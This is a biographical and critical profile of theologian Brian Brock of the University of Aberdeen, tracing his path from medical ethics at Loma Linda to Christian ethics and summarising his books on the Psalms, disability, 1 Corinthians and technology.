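# Brian Brock, Christian ethicist at the University of Aberdeen: career, books and views on technology

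## How did Brian Brock come to Christian ethics?

Brian Brock (born 1970) is an American theologian who teaches at the University of Aberdeen in Scotland. He joined the university in 2004 and now holds a personal chair, a professorship awarded for an individual's own work, in Moral and Practical Theology. He writes on the Bible's place in ethics, on technology, on disability and on what it means to be a creature. He trained in biology and then in medical ethics, and turned to theology because he thought the medical ethics he had learned could not answer the questions arising in hospitals.

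### Christian ethics and practical theology

Christian ethics, also called moral theology, is the academic study of how Christians should live and act. Moral theologians argue from scripture, from doctrine (what the churches teach about God, creation, sin and salvation) and from the writings of earlier Christians. Practical theologians start from what people and congregations do, and ask what faith means there. If a hospital wanted to keep a dying newborn on a ventilator for the sake of its organs, a moral theologian might begin with Christian teaching on killing or on the human body, while a practical theologian might begin with what the surgeons, nurses and parents are doing and the words they use for it.

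On his University of Aberdeen staff page, *Professor Brian Brock*, Brock explains why he wants to do moral and practical theology together. He says that practical theologians in the English-speaking world have mostly become interpreters of contemporary culture. He thinks moral theologians need their example because they tend to drift into abstractions that seem to have no bearing on daily decisions. In return, moral theologians can remind practical theologians that interpretation has limits, which Brock takes to be those of Christian doctrine. He sees practical questions as the "critical furnace" in which Christians find out what their faith means, and he rejects the idea that an ethicist first works out what Christians know and then applies it to cases.

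In a 2010 interview, which he later published as the chapter *Technology, Precursors, Resistance* (2014), Brock offered two questions for Christian ethics in place of a search for the right rules: how do we receive God's sustenance, and how does God rule human society? The first leads him to food and fertility, and the two together bring in politics and the church. In the book's *Introduction* (2014), its editor Kenneth Oakes, who studied theology at Aberdeen, compares this approach with Martin Luther's. Oakes points out that when Luther explained in his Small Catechism what it means to believe in God the Creator, he went straight to shoes, clothing, houses, fields and livestock. Oakes admits to being a "completely partial observer", but the comparison is fair, since Brock will go from a creed to factory work or farming within a page.

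### Baytown

Brock grew up in Baytown, Texas, an oil town on the Houston ship channel, next to what AI and Faith's *Interview with Brian Brock* calls the largest refinery in the world. He told AI and Faith, an interfaith organisation that he advises on ethics and disability, that this taught him "what it means to live across the fence from big business", and he traces many of his questions about technology companies to the experience. He was in his early fifties at the time of the interview and had written about technology for two decades, so some of the connection may be hindsight. But the lesson he draws is fairly specific. He says that someone who starts from life beside a refinery can ask what people are already sacrificing for the future that a company promises.

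Brock recalls that long before he read any academic theology, he learned at home from the "simple Bible-believing Christians" around him how to talk about ordinary things in biblical language. He earned a BA in biology from Colorado Christian University in 1993.

In the late 1990s he also worked for his home-town newspaper, the *Baytown Sun*, as an investigative reporter and editorial writer. The job is usually dated 1997 to 1999, but he gained a diploma at Oxford in 1997 and a master's degree in London in 1999. A full-time master's course in Britain normally lasts a year, so he would have had about a year free between the two qualifications, and he may also have gone home to work in the summers. This is a guess, and the evidence does not support a more exact date than the late 1990s. The newspaper is not part of the account he gave AI and Faith of how he came to theology.

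### Loma Linda

Brock's path to Christian ethics began at Loma Linda University, a Seventh-day Adventist institution in southern California with a large medical school, where he took an MA in biomedical and clinical ethics. The University of Aberdeen and Loma Linda University's *All smiles* both date the degree to 1996.

According to AI and Faith, Brock came across two projects that troubled him while he was a student. In one, researchers were studying how to transplant hearts from infant baboons into human infants. In the other, a team was keeping six to eight anencephalic babies alive in incubators to harvest their organs. Anencephalic babies develop without most of the brain and part of the skull. Brock remembers objecting to how the teams justified their work, which was "with a theology I didn't recognize". He realised that he would have to study more theology before he could answer them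 intelligently.

Both projects were responses to the same shortage. Some babies have hearts so badly formed that a transplant is their best chance of living. Until the late 1980s, however, American doctors had no accepted criteria for declaring a child under five brain-dead (Fukushima 2025, *Challenges to overcome obstacles for pediatric donor heart availability*), so almost no infant hearts were available. Surgeons considered taking hearts from animals and dying infants instead. At Loma Linda, Leonard Bailey's team set up a colony of infant baboons, and on 26 October 1984 it transplanted a baboon's heart into a newborn girl known in the newspapers as Baby Fae. She lived for 20 days. Bailey's group continued animal experiments into the mid-2000s to prepare for more such transplants, so Brock would have found the baboon research still in progress.

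The project with the anencephalic babies is harder to place in his student years. Loma Linda announced it in December 1987, when Joyce Peabody of the medical center told the Los Angeles Times (1987) that the hospital had "dealt with the ethical, medical and legal concerns". Two months later, a hospital spokesman described the method to the same newspaper (*Baby Missing Most of Brain Kept Alive as Organ Donor*). Staff gave the infant oxygen and mechanical help with breathing, which kept the organs healthy "while the baby dies". Critics replied that doctors should not prolong a patient's life for someone else's benefit. They also feared that the treatment would make the moment of death hard to determine, so surgeons might remove organs from a baby who was still alive.

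In March 1988 the hospital took its fifth such infant off the respirator after seven days. She was still breathing on her own and would probably never be able to donate her heart or liver, the Los Angeles Times' *Organ Donor Baby's Support Removed* reported. By April, seven cases had produced no successes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Infant Organ-Harvesting Plan at UCSF Thrown Into Limbo*.

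The seven cases fit Brock's "six to eight" babies, but they date from 1988 and he took his degree in 1996. By then the practice had more or less stopped in the United States. The law required a donor to be dead before surgeons removed any organ necessary for life, and most anencephalic infants do not meet the criteria for brain death. Florida's supreme court refused to let parents donate their baby's organs. The American Medical Association's ethics council called such donation "a matter of debate rather than practice" in a mid-1990s report, now part of the AMA's *Anencephalic newborns as organ donors* (2022). The council struggled with the question from 1988 to 1995, according to *AMA Code Says* (2004) in the association's ethics journal.

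Brock therefore most likely encountered the anencephalic babies as a case that people at Loma Linda were still arguing over, rather than seeing them himself. The University of Aberdeen's *Alumni of the year award for pioneer of disability theology* (2018) supports this reading. In it, he traces his doctoral research to "discussions of real-world ethical dilemmas" at the medical school's weekly Ethical Grand Rounds. The interviewers were paraphrasing him when they placed the babies in the mid-1990s, so the mistake may well be theirs. The correction barely affects his account, since it was the quality of the arguments that sent him to theology. Unfortunately, he did not tell AI and Faith what those arguments were.

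Brock was training in medical ethics. By his account, the field had early roots in Christian theology, but by his time it was dominated by an ethics of principles in the manner of Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher who held that moral rules must bind every rational person alike. Most medical ethicists who still thought of themselves as theological worked with a general "religious" or "Judeo-Christian" ethic, which Brock found "a pretty pale and distant caricature of my experience of the church". Then he read *Suffering Presence*, a book on disability, medicine, technology and the church by the American theologian Stanley Hauerwas, and was "stunned and immediately converted". He says his career has not moved far from that book's basic outlook.

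Brock also wanted to know why health care was absorbing more and more money in every developed economy. He told AI and Faith that part of the explanation was that everybody assumed new technology was better and therefore necessary. The longer he looked, the harder he found it to see how modern people could judge something to be both new and bad.

### Oxford and London

Hauerwas was among those who advised Brock to go to Britain. Hauerwas had taught his readers to take the older Christian tradition seriously, although he did not work on it much himself, and Brock thought that knowledge of it was deeper in Europe. Brock jokes that on this point he followed "Stanley's advice rather than his example". He took the diploma in theology at Oxford in 1997 and then moved to King's College London, where he completed an MA in 1999 and a doctorate in 2003, both in Christian ethics.

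Sources differ on where Brock earned his doctorate and on the title of the degree. John Dyer's review of the book that grew out of the thesis, *Christian Ethics in a Technological Age*, places the thesis at "St. John's College". This is a mistake, because the University of Aberdeen names King's and Brock speaks of his supervisors in London. Aberdeen lists the degree as a DPhil, while the Henry Center's *Brian Brock*, a short biography from an American evangelical study centre, lists a PhD. Both abbreviations stand for Doctor of Philosophy, but DPhil is the Oxford usage and King's awards the PhD, so PhD is probably correct.

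The title of the thesis begins *A theological examination of contemporary deliberation about the development of new technologies*, continues "with reference to M. Heidegger, M. Foucault, and G. Grant", and ends "discovering our dwelling". Martin Heidegger was a German philosopher who thought of technology more as a way of seeing the world than as a collection of machines. Michel Foucault, a Frenchman, and George Grant, a Canadian, both drew on his work.

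As the key word "deliberation" in the title suggests, Brock was asking how modern societies make decisions about technologies that do not exist yet, and what a theologian should think of the way they do it. Governments had an official procedure called technology assessment. The Theopolis Institute, an American Christian study centre, describes it as an attempt to estimate a new technology's consequences in advance, so that it can bring profit to companies and also serve the public good. Brock questioned this kind of thinking as a whole, beyond any particular forecast. He sees the same habit of mind in people who look for a methodical plan to eradicate a disease and people who look for moral rules, or at least rules about how to deliberate, in order to do right. He argued that this approach runs into trouble when an unprecedented technology appears, and that this is a problem for modern ethical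 theory as a whole.

Brock's primary supervisor was Michael Banner, an English moral theologian who had moved to Trinity College, Cambridge, by the time he endorsed Brock's *Christian Ethics in a Technological Age* (2010). Brock had already learned from Hauerwas an idea that goes back to the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, that the words people have for things shape what they notice and so what they do. Banner showed him how to apply it. A theologian can use a sociologist's observations to find the gaps between what people say they are doing and what they actually do, gaps that in Brock's experience can be "genuinely stupendous". This method would have been useful to Brock, who had sat through the discussions at Loma Linda.

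Brock's secondary supervisor, Colin Gunton, was a systematic theologian, a specialist in how Christian doctrines fit together. He taught Brock to read Karl Barth, the Swiss Protestant who insisted that theology must begin with God's own speech, not human religious experience. Brock credits Barth, as Gunton presented him, with showing how scripture can change the way a reader perceives the world.

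### Erlangen

After finishing his doctorate, Brock did postdoctoral study at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg in Germany in 2003 and 2004. He studied under Hans G. Ulrich, a Protestant ethicist whom Brock describes as an old-fashioned philologist, a scholar who works out the meaning of texts through close attention to their language. Ulrich took the connection between words, perception and action further than Hauerwas or Banner had in teaching Brock, and extended it to everyday speech. In the dispute over the anencephalic babies, for example, a doctor who calls a newborn a patient and a doctor who calls the same newborn a donor have each partly decided what to do before consulting any principle. An ethicist like Ulrich would want to examine those words first.

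Brock later edited a volume of Ulrich's essays in English, *Transfigured Not Conformed: Christian Ethics in a Hermeneutic Key*, and its title gives a fair idea of the approach. Hermeneutics is the theory of interpretation. "Transfigured Not Conformed" echoes the apostle Paul, who told the Christians in Rome not to conform to the present world but to let God transform them by renewing their minds. On this view, an ethicist should first help people see and name their situation differently, and only later, if at all, ask which rule applies.

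In Germany Brock wrote *Singing the Ethos of God*, his book on scripture and ethics. It came out in 2007, three years before the revised thesis, so readers have taken it for the earlier work. Brock explains that he wrote the thesis first and that the order of publication was a matter of logistics. While he was writing the scripture book, his wife Stephanie, a neonatal nurse, gave birth to their first child, Adam. Adam nearly died in his first week and survived in an incubator; his parents learned only afterwards that he has Down syndrome. Brock had already finished the first version of the technology book by then, so his writing about medicine and technology did not begin with Adam's birth. He says that what he had written in that book helped him understand what was happening to his family.

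Years later, Brock called Ulrich "the modern theologian I most want to be like when I grow up". Brock left Erlangen in October 2004, when Aberdeen appointed him to his first full-time academic post, a lectureship in moral and practical theology.

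## What has he done at Aberdeen, and with whom?

Brock has taught at Aberdeen for more than twenty years. He has written or edited about a dozen books with others, mostly Aberdeen colleagues and his former teachers and students.

### From lecturer to professor

Brock started as a lecturer in October 2004 and later became a Reader, a British rank just below professor that universities award mainly for research. The date of his promotion is uncertain, but he was a Reader by 2016 at the latest, because the Swedish bookseller Akademibokhandeln calls him one in its entry for a book he published that year. He may have been one for several years by then, since Lutterworth Press's *Brian Brock*, an undated author biography that mentions a book from 2012, also gives him the title.

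Brock became a professor in 2018. The University of Aberdeen lists him as holding a personal chair in Moral and Practical Theology, in its School of Divinity, History, Philosophy, and Art History. AI and Faith mistakenly calls the chair endowed. Donors pay for an endowed chair, and the university normally looks for a new professor when the old one leaves. Brock got his chair by promotion, and it will end when he leaves.

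He was also a visiting scholar at Duke Divinity School in North Carolina, where Hauerwas taught, in 2008 and 2009, and in 2014 he visited the Theological University of the Reformed Churches in Kampen, a small Calvinist institution in the Netherlands. He has since published a chapter in Dutch on discipleship and another in a volume honouring Ad de Bruijne, an ethicist who taught at Kampen.

### The Aberdeen approach

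Brock calls his way of joining moral and practical theology "the Aberdeen approach". According to the University of Aberdeen staff page, he and his colleagues study faith more as something people live than as a set of beliefs they hold, and their inquiries begin and end with practices. Brock adds that hardly any two people in these disciplines understand them in the same way, and that Aberdeen is a rare exception. He is praising his own department, but the number of books its members have produced together gives his claim some support.

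Brock has written about rubbish in both English and German, and the subject shows why he thinks moral theology and practical theology need each other. A moral theologian who starts from doctrine might say that God made the world good and that people should look after it. Almost everyone in the church would agree, but that wouldn't help a city decide where to put its waste. A practical theologian would look at what households throw away, who collects it and who lives next to the dump. That study could go on for ever, because there is always another layer of habit, class or advertising to interpret, but the doctrine of creation gives the practical theologian a reason to stop and make a judgement.

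Scripture is the third part of the approach. Brock wants to know how God uses the Bible to form a people with a distinctive ethos, or shared way of life. He says he constantly asks how people's reading of scripture affects their reading of the culture around them, and vice versa. For example, a congregation that has absorbed the assumptions of advertising will probably read them into the parables.

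Brock complains that ethicists and practical theologians "too rarely venture beyond methodological considerations". The subjects he lists for further study include outsourcing, prison policy, energy, propaganda and Britain's National Health Service. He has not covered all of these, but he has written about assisted suicide in a society of debtors, the idea of original markets and, with Nick Watson, whether Christians should box.

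Brock's approach leaves open how to decide between a congregation's experience and a doctrine when they conflict. Since he lets doctrine limit interpretation, doctrine would seem to prevail. But churches differ in doctrine, and a Baptist and a Catholic interpreting the same baptism would set different limits. Brock himself works across these differences. He grew up among Bible-believing Christians in Texas, and since 2012 he has sat on the theological commission of a Scottish Episcopal diocese, Aberdeen and Orkney.

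### John Swinton and disability theology

Brock's most frequent collaborator at Aberdeen is John Swinton, a Scottish practical theologian who worked as a nurse and then as a hospital chaplain before he became an academic. Together they cover both halves of the Aberdeen approach, because Swinton had spent years with people who had mental illnesses or learning disabilities, while Brock's background was in medical ethics and German theology.

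Their first joint book, *Theology, Disability and the New Genetics: Why Science Needs the Church* (2007), came out when genetic testing was making it easier for doctors to find conditions such as Down syndrome before birth. The subtitle reverses the more usual advice that churches need to catch up with science.

*Disability in the Christian Tradition* (2012) is the more widely useful of the two. In this 528-page reader, modern scholars introduce earlier Christian writers, from the church fathers to Hauerwas, and present extracts from their work on disability or human weakness. Brock and Swinton collected the texts so that students of the subject could check whether the older tradition had little to offer them, or treated disability simply as a punishment for sin, as they had often assumed. Most of these writers had no concept of disability in the modern sense, so the editors risked reading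 one into the texts they selected. The *Journal of Religion, Disability & Health* devoted an issue to the book in 2013, for which Brock wrote an article revisiting the project.

The two also edited *A Graceful Embrace*, a collection of theological essays on adoption. Brock's chapter, subtitled "Naming, Dominion and Domination", is about language, children and God. Adoptive parents sometimes have to decide whether to change a child's name, so the subject suits Brock, who had learned from Ulrich how much words matter. He also wrote a companion piece on Genesis 2, where God brings the animals to Adam to see what he will name them.

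Other people at Aberdeen have joined this work. Brock and Léon van Ommen, a practical theologian who studies autism and worship, edited *Disciples and Friends* (2022), a book of essays in Swinton's honour. Brock and Grant Macaskill, a New Testament scholar, wrote the introduction to a set of articles on disability and biblical studies. All three wrote a paper with eight others on doing postgraduate research in a neurodiverse group, one that includes autistic people and others whose minds work in less common ways. Brock was also a founding member of the university's centre for the study of autism and Christian community, and of its Friendship House initiative. Friendship Houses began at American seminaries, where theology students share a home with people who have intellectual disabilities.

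Outside the university, Brock joined the executive committee of the charity Archway in 2017. According to Mars Hill Audio's *Brian R. Brock*, Archway runs homes for adults with special needs and gives families a break from caring for their children. Committee members have to think about staffing and money as well as the meaning of care. This work is probably closer to what Brock means by lived faith than academic conferences are.

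In 2018 Loma Linda University named him its alumnus of the year, though his career in theology began with his objections to what researchers there were doing to infants.

### Bernd Wannenwetsch and the letter to Corinth

Bernd Wannenwetsch, born in 1959, is a German Protestant pastor and theologian. IxTheo's *Wannenwetsch, Bernd 1959-*, an entry in a bibliographic database for theology, lists him as a lecturer in ethics at Oxford and a fellow of Harris Manchester College there. Brock has written for at least three volumes that Wannenwetsch edited or co-edited, including one on Dietrich Bonhoeffer's poetry. They share an interest in worship as a source of ethics.

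Together they wrote a two-volume commentary on Paul's first letter to the Corinthians, about 550 pages in total. The first volume, *The Malady of the Christian Body* (2016), has a foreword by Hauerwas. The second, *The Therapy of the Christian Body* (2018), has one by Douglas Campbell, a specialist on Paul at Duke. Ethicists usually quote the verses they need and leave full commentaries on books of the Bible to biblical scholars.

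Brock and Wannenwetsch call the work a "theological exposition". A historical commentator tries to reconstruct what Paul meant and what was happening in Corinth in the 50s AD. A theological expositor uses that research but reads the letter as addressed to Christians now, who may share the Corinthians' troubles. The Corinthians had split into factions and were taking each other to court. One man was living with his father's wife, and the better-off members were eating the Lord's Supper before the poor arrived.

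The medical titles suggest reading the church as a body, with the lawsuits and the greedy suppers as symptoms. A doctor who treated each symptom separately might miss the disease, so Paul's letter becomes a course of treatment for the whole community. This suits Brock's suspicion of ethics as a search for rules, since an ethicist who treated the problems separately could extract a rule from Paul's answer to each. The method's weakness is that a reader who expects a single disease will tend to find one, even where Paul may just have been answering a list of questions from the Corinthians.

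In the twelfth chapter, Paul develops the comparison with a body. He writes that the eye cannot tell the hand "I have no need of you", and that the parts that seem weaker are indispensable. Brock had already discussed the passage in a 2011 article, *Theologizing inclusion*. People who speak of including someone usually picture an existing group making room for an outsider. Paul's comparison does not fit that picture, because a body does not exist first and then admit a hand. On this reading, a congregation with no place for a man with Down syndrome is ungenerous and also lacks a part of itself, and it may not know what that part was for.

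Brock has also returned to 1 Corinthians in writing about parenting and sport. In chapter 11, Paul tells the Corinthians to wait for one another when they meet to eat, and Brock borrowed the phrase as the title of a chapter in a book on parenting. His 2012 article *Discipline, sport and the religion of winners* examines chapter 9, where Paul tells his readers to run so as to win the prize. Coaches and sports chaplains are fond of that verse, but the article's title suggests that Brock is less comfortable with it. He later edited a collection on theology, disability and sport with Watson and Kevin Hargaden.

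### Hauerwas and Ulrich

A book by Hauerwas had converted Brock, and Hauerwas later helped to send him to Britain. *Beginnings: Interrogating Hauerwas* (2016) records conversations in which Brock questions Hauerwas. Hargaden, then a doctoral candidate at Aberdeen, edited the 348-page book, which Mars Hill Audio describes as an extensive cross-examination of Hauerwas's theology. Two years earlier, Brock had himself answered an interviewer's questions in *Captive to Christ, Open to the World*.

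The form suits Hauerwas, who has written mostly essays and has never set out his position systematically in one work. A patient questioner can ask him how an essay from the 1970s fits with one from the 2000s. Brock was well prepared, but he was also an admirer, and a more hostile questioner might have pressed Hauerwas on different points. Dublin City University held a symposium on the book in 2018.

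Brock's other main teacher, Ulrich, wrote mainly in German, and English-speaking ethicists knew him largely through his students. Brock edited *Transfigured Not Conformed* (2022), the first full-length book of Ulrich's work in English. He has since written a memorial article on Ulrich for the journal *Studies in Christian Ethics*.

Two other collections continue the same German line. *The Freedom of a Christian Ethicist*, which Brock edited with Michael Mawson, then a colleague at Aberdeen, is about the Reformation's legacy for Christian ethics. In his own chapter, Brock uses Luther's writing on Mary to interpret Barth's idea of God's command. *How To Do Christian Ethics*, which he edited with N. Hamilton and D. R. Patterson, has the subtitle *Living the Grammar of Christian Life Every Day*. The term "grammar" comes from Wittgenstein. On this view, Christians learn to live well much as native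 speakers learn the rules of their language, by practice among people who already know how rather than by looking them up. Brock's contribution is one of his essays on garbage.

### Doctoral students

Brock spends much of his time on master's and doctoral students. The University of Aberdeen says that he has supervised more than thirty doctorates to completion, and names seventeen students who have published their theses. This is a high proportion in a field where many dissertations are never published.

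Their subjects follow his list of practical questions fairly closely. Allen Calhoun wrote on tax law, Emily Hill on marketing, Hargaden on wealth in a neoliberal economy and Andrew Draper on race and place. Others worked on scripture, including Andrew Errington, who wrote on wisdom in Proverbs. Michael Laffin wrote about Luther's politics and then stayed on. The University of Aberdeen's *Two World-leading Scholars Appointed in Divinity* names him and Brock as theological ethics staff.

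Two of the students studied Jacques Ellul (1912–1994), a French sociologist and lay theologian. Ellul argued that modern societies look for the most efficient method in every area of life, and that this search is now beyond anyone's control. Jacob Marques Rollison examined presence and communication in Ellul's work. Michael Morelli compared Ellul with Paul Virilio, a French theorist of speed who held that whoever invents a technology also invents its accidents, as the inventor of the ship invented the shipwreck. Morelli presents Ellul and Virilio as the start of a theological tradition.

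A former student of Brock's, who wrote a thesis on Ellul and Virilio, introduces a conversation with him in Personalist Manifesto(s)'s *Joining Creation's Praise* and calls him an excellent supervisor and "a big influence". Brock reread the thesis when it became a book, and endorsed it. A former student introducing a conversation with Brock is unlikely to be neutral, but in 2022 the Aberdeen University Students' Association also named him the university's best supervisor of postgraduate research.

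Many of the students have kept working with him. Hargaden, who has edited or co-edited two of Brock's books, went on to the Jesuit Centre for Faith and Justice in Dublin. Brock gave the centre's annual lecture in 2024, on euthanasia from a disability perspective. A group this close can develop ideas quickly because its members share a vocabulary, but they may find it harder to notice when outsiders don't understand them.

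### The journal, the series and the society

Brock has helped to run the *Journal of Disability & Religion* since 2016 and is its managing editor, alongside Swinton and the American moral theologian Jana Bennett. In 2022 the journal published a long exchange about his book *Wondrously Wounded*. The University of Aberdeen lists ten pieces by Brock in that issue, most of them short replies to reviewers. An editor should be careful about giving so much space to his own book, though the field is small and few other journals would have taken on such a discussion.

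Brock founded and edits T&T Clark Enquiries in Theological Ethics, a series of academic monographs, with Susan Parsons, a British ethicist known for her work on feminist theology. Such series matter to young scholars, who usually need a first book to get a permanent post.

Brock is now president of the Society for the Study of Christian Ethics, the field's main association in Britain, a post that Parsons and Wannenwetsch have both held. He took over from Neil Messer on 7 September 2024, according to the programme in the society's *Annual Conference* (2024), and gave the closing remarks that day at a conference in York on decline. The president chairs the committee and the general meetings, and has a casting vote when members are evenly divided.

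Members of the Society for the Study of Christian Ethics elect a president for one three-year term under its *Constitution*, so Brock's term should run until September 2027.

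## What do his books on scripture, disability and creation argue?

Brock is the sole author of six books. One, from 2010, is about technology. The other five are about scripture, disability and creation, and in them he keeps returning to the idea that people have to see their situation truthfully before they can decide what to do.

### Singing the Ethos of God

Brock decided to write *Singing the Ethos of God* (2007) after an Oxford seminar on the use of the Bible in Christian ethics. In an account for the John Wesley Fellows, an American network of Methodist scholars, he describes leading biblical scholars and moral theologians trying to work out what a few classic passages meant for ethics. "The results were disastrous," he writes. In his view, they relied so heavily on critical methods that they no longer knew how to handle the text directly. He then tried biblical commentaries but found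 little in them about current moral questions.

Earlier theologians, by contrast, often addressed contentious moral questions in biblical commentaries. Thomas Aquinas, whom most students know only through his *Summa Theologiae*, lectured almost entirely on books of the Bible. John Calvin lectured or preached on scripture for at least an hour every day. Brock wanted to know what these theologians could do that participants in the Oxford seminar could not.

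Brock begins *Singing the Ethos of God* with five modern approaches to the Bible and ethics, which the Old Testament scholar Gordon Wenham (2009) reviews in *Reflections on Singing the Ethos of God*. Some scholars concentrate on the reader's own standpoint. Brock agrees with the feminist Elisabeth Schüssler Fiorenza, one of this group, that nobody interprets without commitments, but he does not share her view that the Bible is oppressive. Communitarians hold that people read the Bible properly in the church. Specialists in biblical ethics describe the moral teaching of each biblical book and then try to combine the results, but Brock complains that they neglect the Old Testament in favour of the New. Among the biblical theologians, he praises John Webster for concluding that theology is exegesis, the close interpretation of scripture, but points out that Webster mostly interpreted other theologians.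 Dietrich Bonhoeffer, the German pastor whom the Nazis executed in 1945, comes closest to the approach Brock wants. Bonhoeffer treated the Psalms as texts for meditation, and the Hebrew word for meditating is closer in meaning to speaking aloud than to thinking silently.

Brock chose the Psalms because Christians had prayed and sung them daily for centuries. Psalms are often both about God and addressed to him, so anyone who uses them has to think and pray at the same time. Luther called the Psalter a primer that teaches believers what to feel. Brock considers this a matter of ethics because he agrees with Augustine and Luther that people act on what they love. A man may know that greed is wrong and still love money. Another rule against greed won't change him much, but years of giving thanks for other things might.

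Brock compares the Christian to a traveller who wants to settle in a foreign country. She starts by learning the language, and slowly discovers that she is learning a way of life. Donald Wood, in *Some Comments on Moral Realism and Scriptural Authority* (2009), infers that Brock must think moral reality exists before anybody describes it, since the traveller does not invent the country. Wood adds that she has to want to belong there, so ethics has to deal with desire as well as conduct. Brock's subtitle, *On the Place of Christian Ethics in Scripture*, reverses ethicists' usual question of what place scripture has in ethics. His teacher Ulrich, in *On Finding Our Place* (2009), explains the title with a Greek word related to "ethos" that means a habitat in which a creature can live.

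The middle of the book covers Augustine and Luther. Brock opens with Augustine's early dislike of the Bible and, according to the Theopolis Institute's *Word made Song* (2011), does not want to make it less strange. Augustine at first questioned scripture but later questioned himself in light of it, and he came to love God as he prayed the Psalms. Brock takes this as evidence that readers have to change morally to read well. He then follows both men's commentaries verse by verse, studying the Psalms "in operation", as Wannenwetsch puts it in *Conversing with the Saints as they Converse with Scripture* (2009), before offering his own interpretation.

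That interpretation comes at the end, with Psalms 130 and 104. Psalm 130 starts with a cry from the depths, and the speaker can do nothing but call on God and wait. Brock reads it as the birth of faith, because people who take over its words learn to hope for something they cannot bring about. Psalm 104 praises God for springs, wild donkeys, wine and lions. He reads it as the growth of faith, because those who join in the praise come to see a very mixed world as one order. He also mentions environmental and medical ethics and asks whether it is ever right to lie, but he settles none of these questions at length.

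### The debate of 2009

The *European Journal of Theology* devoted a special issue to the book in 2009, after a symposium in Cambridge. Two of the five respondents, Ulrich and Wannenwetsch, mostly extended Brock's argument. Wenham and Wood raised more challenges to it.

Wenham preferred the communitarians. He thought biblical ethics should rest on the consensus of the universal church, since individual experts will disagree, though he conceded that this consensus can be hard to recover. In his reply, *Attunement to Saints Past and Present* (2009), Brock agreed that the church is the right place for interpretation, but complained that communitarians are so sure they are the church that they stop reading closely. He wrote that the Bible is God's book and that God may use it to discipline or even reject people who call themselves the church. This is a good answer to complacency, but it gives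 a congregation no way to decide whom to believe when two careful readers disagree.

Wenham also thought that Brock had understated his own case. People remember what they sing, and when they pray a psalm in public worship, they do something close to swearing an oath in court, because they address the words to God in front of witnesses. They have made a promise, whereas someone who hears a law read out can silently decide to ignore it. Wenham's account of how singing might change behaviour is more concrete than anything Brock says about redirecting people's loves.

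The two men disagreed most sharply about moral principles. Brock denies that Christians should try to extract a list of them from the Bible. He argues that Moses delivered the Ten Commandments to Israel and Paul wrote to particular first-century churches, so it takes a theological argument to show how their words bind anyone now. He adds that scholars who look for principles that hold in every culture end up with crude summaries or with statements too abstract to guide anybody. Even with a perfect list, people would still have to work out which principle to apply. Brock's example is Rahab, who hid Israel's spies in her brothel in Jericho. A defender of principles could say that Rahab put saving lives above telling the truth, but she would still have had to see for herself which of the two mattered that night.

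Brock's last reason is that Christians who believe they hold the complete list are claiming to know everything God wants of them, which leaves the Holy Spirit with nothing to teach. He writes that they have "in effect become binitarian", meaning that they believe in two divine persons instead of the three in the creeds.

Wood accepted that ethics begins with seeing one's situation rightly, but he worried that Brock was too wary of metaphysics, the part of theology that describes what God and the world are. In the older doctrine, God was complete without the world and created it freely, and Wood thought this explained why human beings can act with a freedom of their own. He also thought Brock said too little about authority. Brock describes the tradition of biblical interpretation as an "acoustic space" of many voices, but Christians have usually given the creeds more weight than a single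 voice.

Brock replied that the creeds do have authority, and that the urgent problem is how easily people confess them and behave badly. He cites the crusader who professes the right faith while plundering. The Corinthians, too, believed that Christ was Lord, yet some concluded that they could sleep with whom they liked and others gave up sex altogether. In Brock's reading, Paul answers by directing them to what the Spirit is doing in their community. These examples show that correct doctrine is not enough, but they do not answer Wood's question of whether more doctrine would do harm. A crusader can also claim that the Spirit is leading him, and other Christians would then need something like a creed to tell him that he is wrong.

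### Captive to Christ, Open to the World

In *Captive to Christ, Open to the World: On Doing Christian Ethics in Public* (2014), a book of interviews, Brock offers his two questions in place of a search for rules. It is probably the easiest of his books to start with, because an interviewer can stop him and ask what he means.

### Wondrously Wounded

*Wondrously Wounded: Theology, Disability, and the Body of Christ* (2019) is Brock's main work on disability. According to the introduction to Syndicate's 2020 online symposium on the book, Brock would not have written it if he were not the father of Adam, who has autism and Down syndrome.

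Brock argues against thinking of disability as a lack. Christian thinkers have often explained evil as privation, the absence of a good that ought to be there, as blindness is the absence of sight. Thinking about people this way means measuring them against a standard, which divides humanity into those who meet it and those who don't. The first group then asks about the second, "What should we do about them?" Theologians make matters worse when they treat disabled people mainly as a problem for theodicy, the attempt to explain why a good God allows suffering.

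Brock replaces privation with the idea of wonder, which he takes from Augustine's remarks on unusual births. A wonder is an event out of the ordinary through which God may be saying something. Augustine saw the enormous variety of creation in such births, while others took them as signs that creation was broken. Brock writes that the birth of a child like Adam can be regarded as bad luck, as a sign of God's displeasure, or as a work of God that hints at his pleasure in every human life, and he defends the third view. He says people like Adam have "strange vocations" and asks whether everyone else can recognise them. His model is the Good Samaritan, who recognised the man on the road as a person when other travellers saw him as a problem.

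Brock then turns to prenatal screening. Mary responded with a song when the angel told her she would have a child, and he takes this as the pattern for greeting any new human being. He calls screening anti-doxological, the opposite of praise, because its designers meant it to prevent certain kinds of people from being born. A couple who learn of a pregnancy through a table of risks start to assess the child before they welcome it.

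Brock also criticizes Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, whose *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* is the standard statement of the kind of ethics he had studied at Loma Linda. They class some good acts as supererogatory, meaning admirable but beyond what duty requires. Brock calls this a "moral get-out clause" because, if caring for a disabled child counts as heroism, parents who abort to avoid it have not failed in any duty. He argues that Christians cannot let the risk of disability decide whether a pregnancy continues. He also thinks that doctors who rely on fixed principles lose the habit of listening, and then don't know what to do with a patient who doesn't fit those principles.

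The last part of the book is about the church. In 1 Corinthians 12, Paul writes that the Spirit gives each member of Christ's body a gift for the good of the rest. Brock takes "each" literally, so Adam has something to give, and a congregation that merely looks after him has misunderstood him. To experience someone as disabled, he writes, is "to misrecognize them". He also rejects the kinder view that disabled people serve the church by reminding others of their own weakness, because it still reduces their contribution to a lack. In Syndicate he gives an example from the work of Frances Young, a British theologian whose son Arthur has severe learning disabilities. Young and a carer had both noticed Arthur responding gently when they were upset. Young put more emphasis on what Arthur's limitations teach others, while Brock wants to call such moments gifts of the Spirit without qualification.

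Brock says in the preface that he does not tell stories about his son Adam to prove his right to speak. He also fears that ordinary storytelling would misrepresent Adam's life, because Adam may live in "something like a perpetual present tense". Yet he presents Adam as a credible witness to God, and says that living with Adam has changed his view of society. Miguel Romero, a contributor to the symposium who grew up with a disabled brother, asked whether anyone could criticise the book without seeming to dismiss Brock's experience. His worry is fair, because readers cannot check what Brock has seen in Adam.

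The "wounded" of the title refers both to disabled people and to Jacob, who wrestled with God by a river at night and came away with a limp and a new name, Israel. Brock uses the story to argue that the people who need wounding are those who worship being normal and able.

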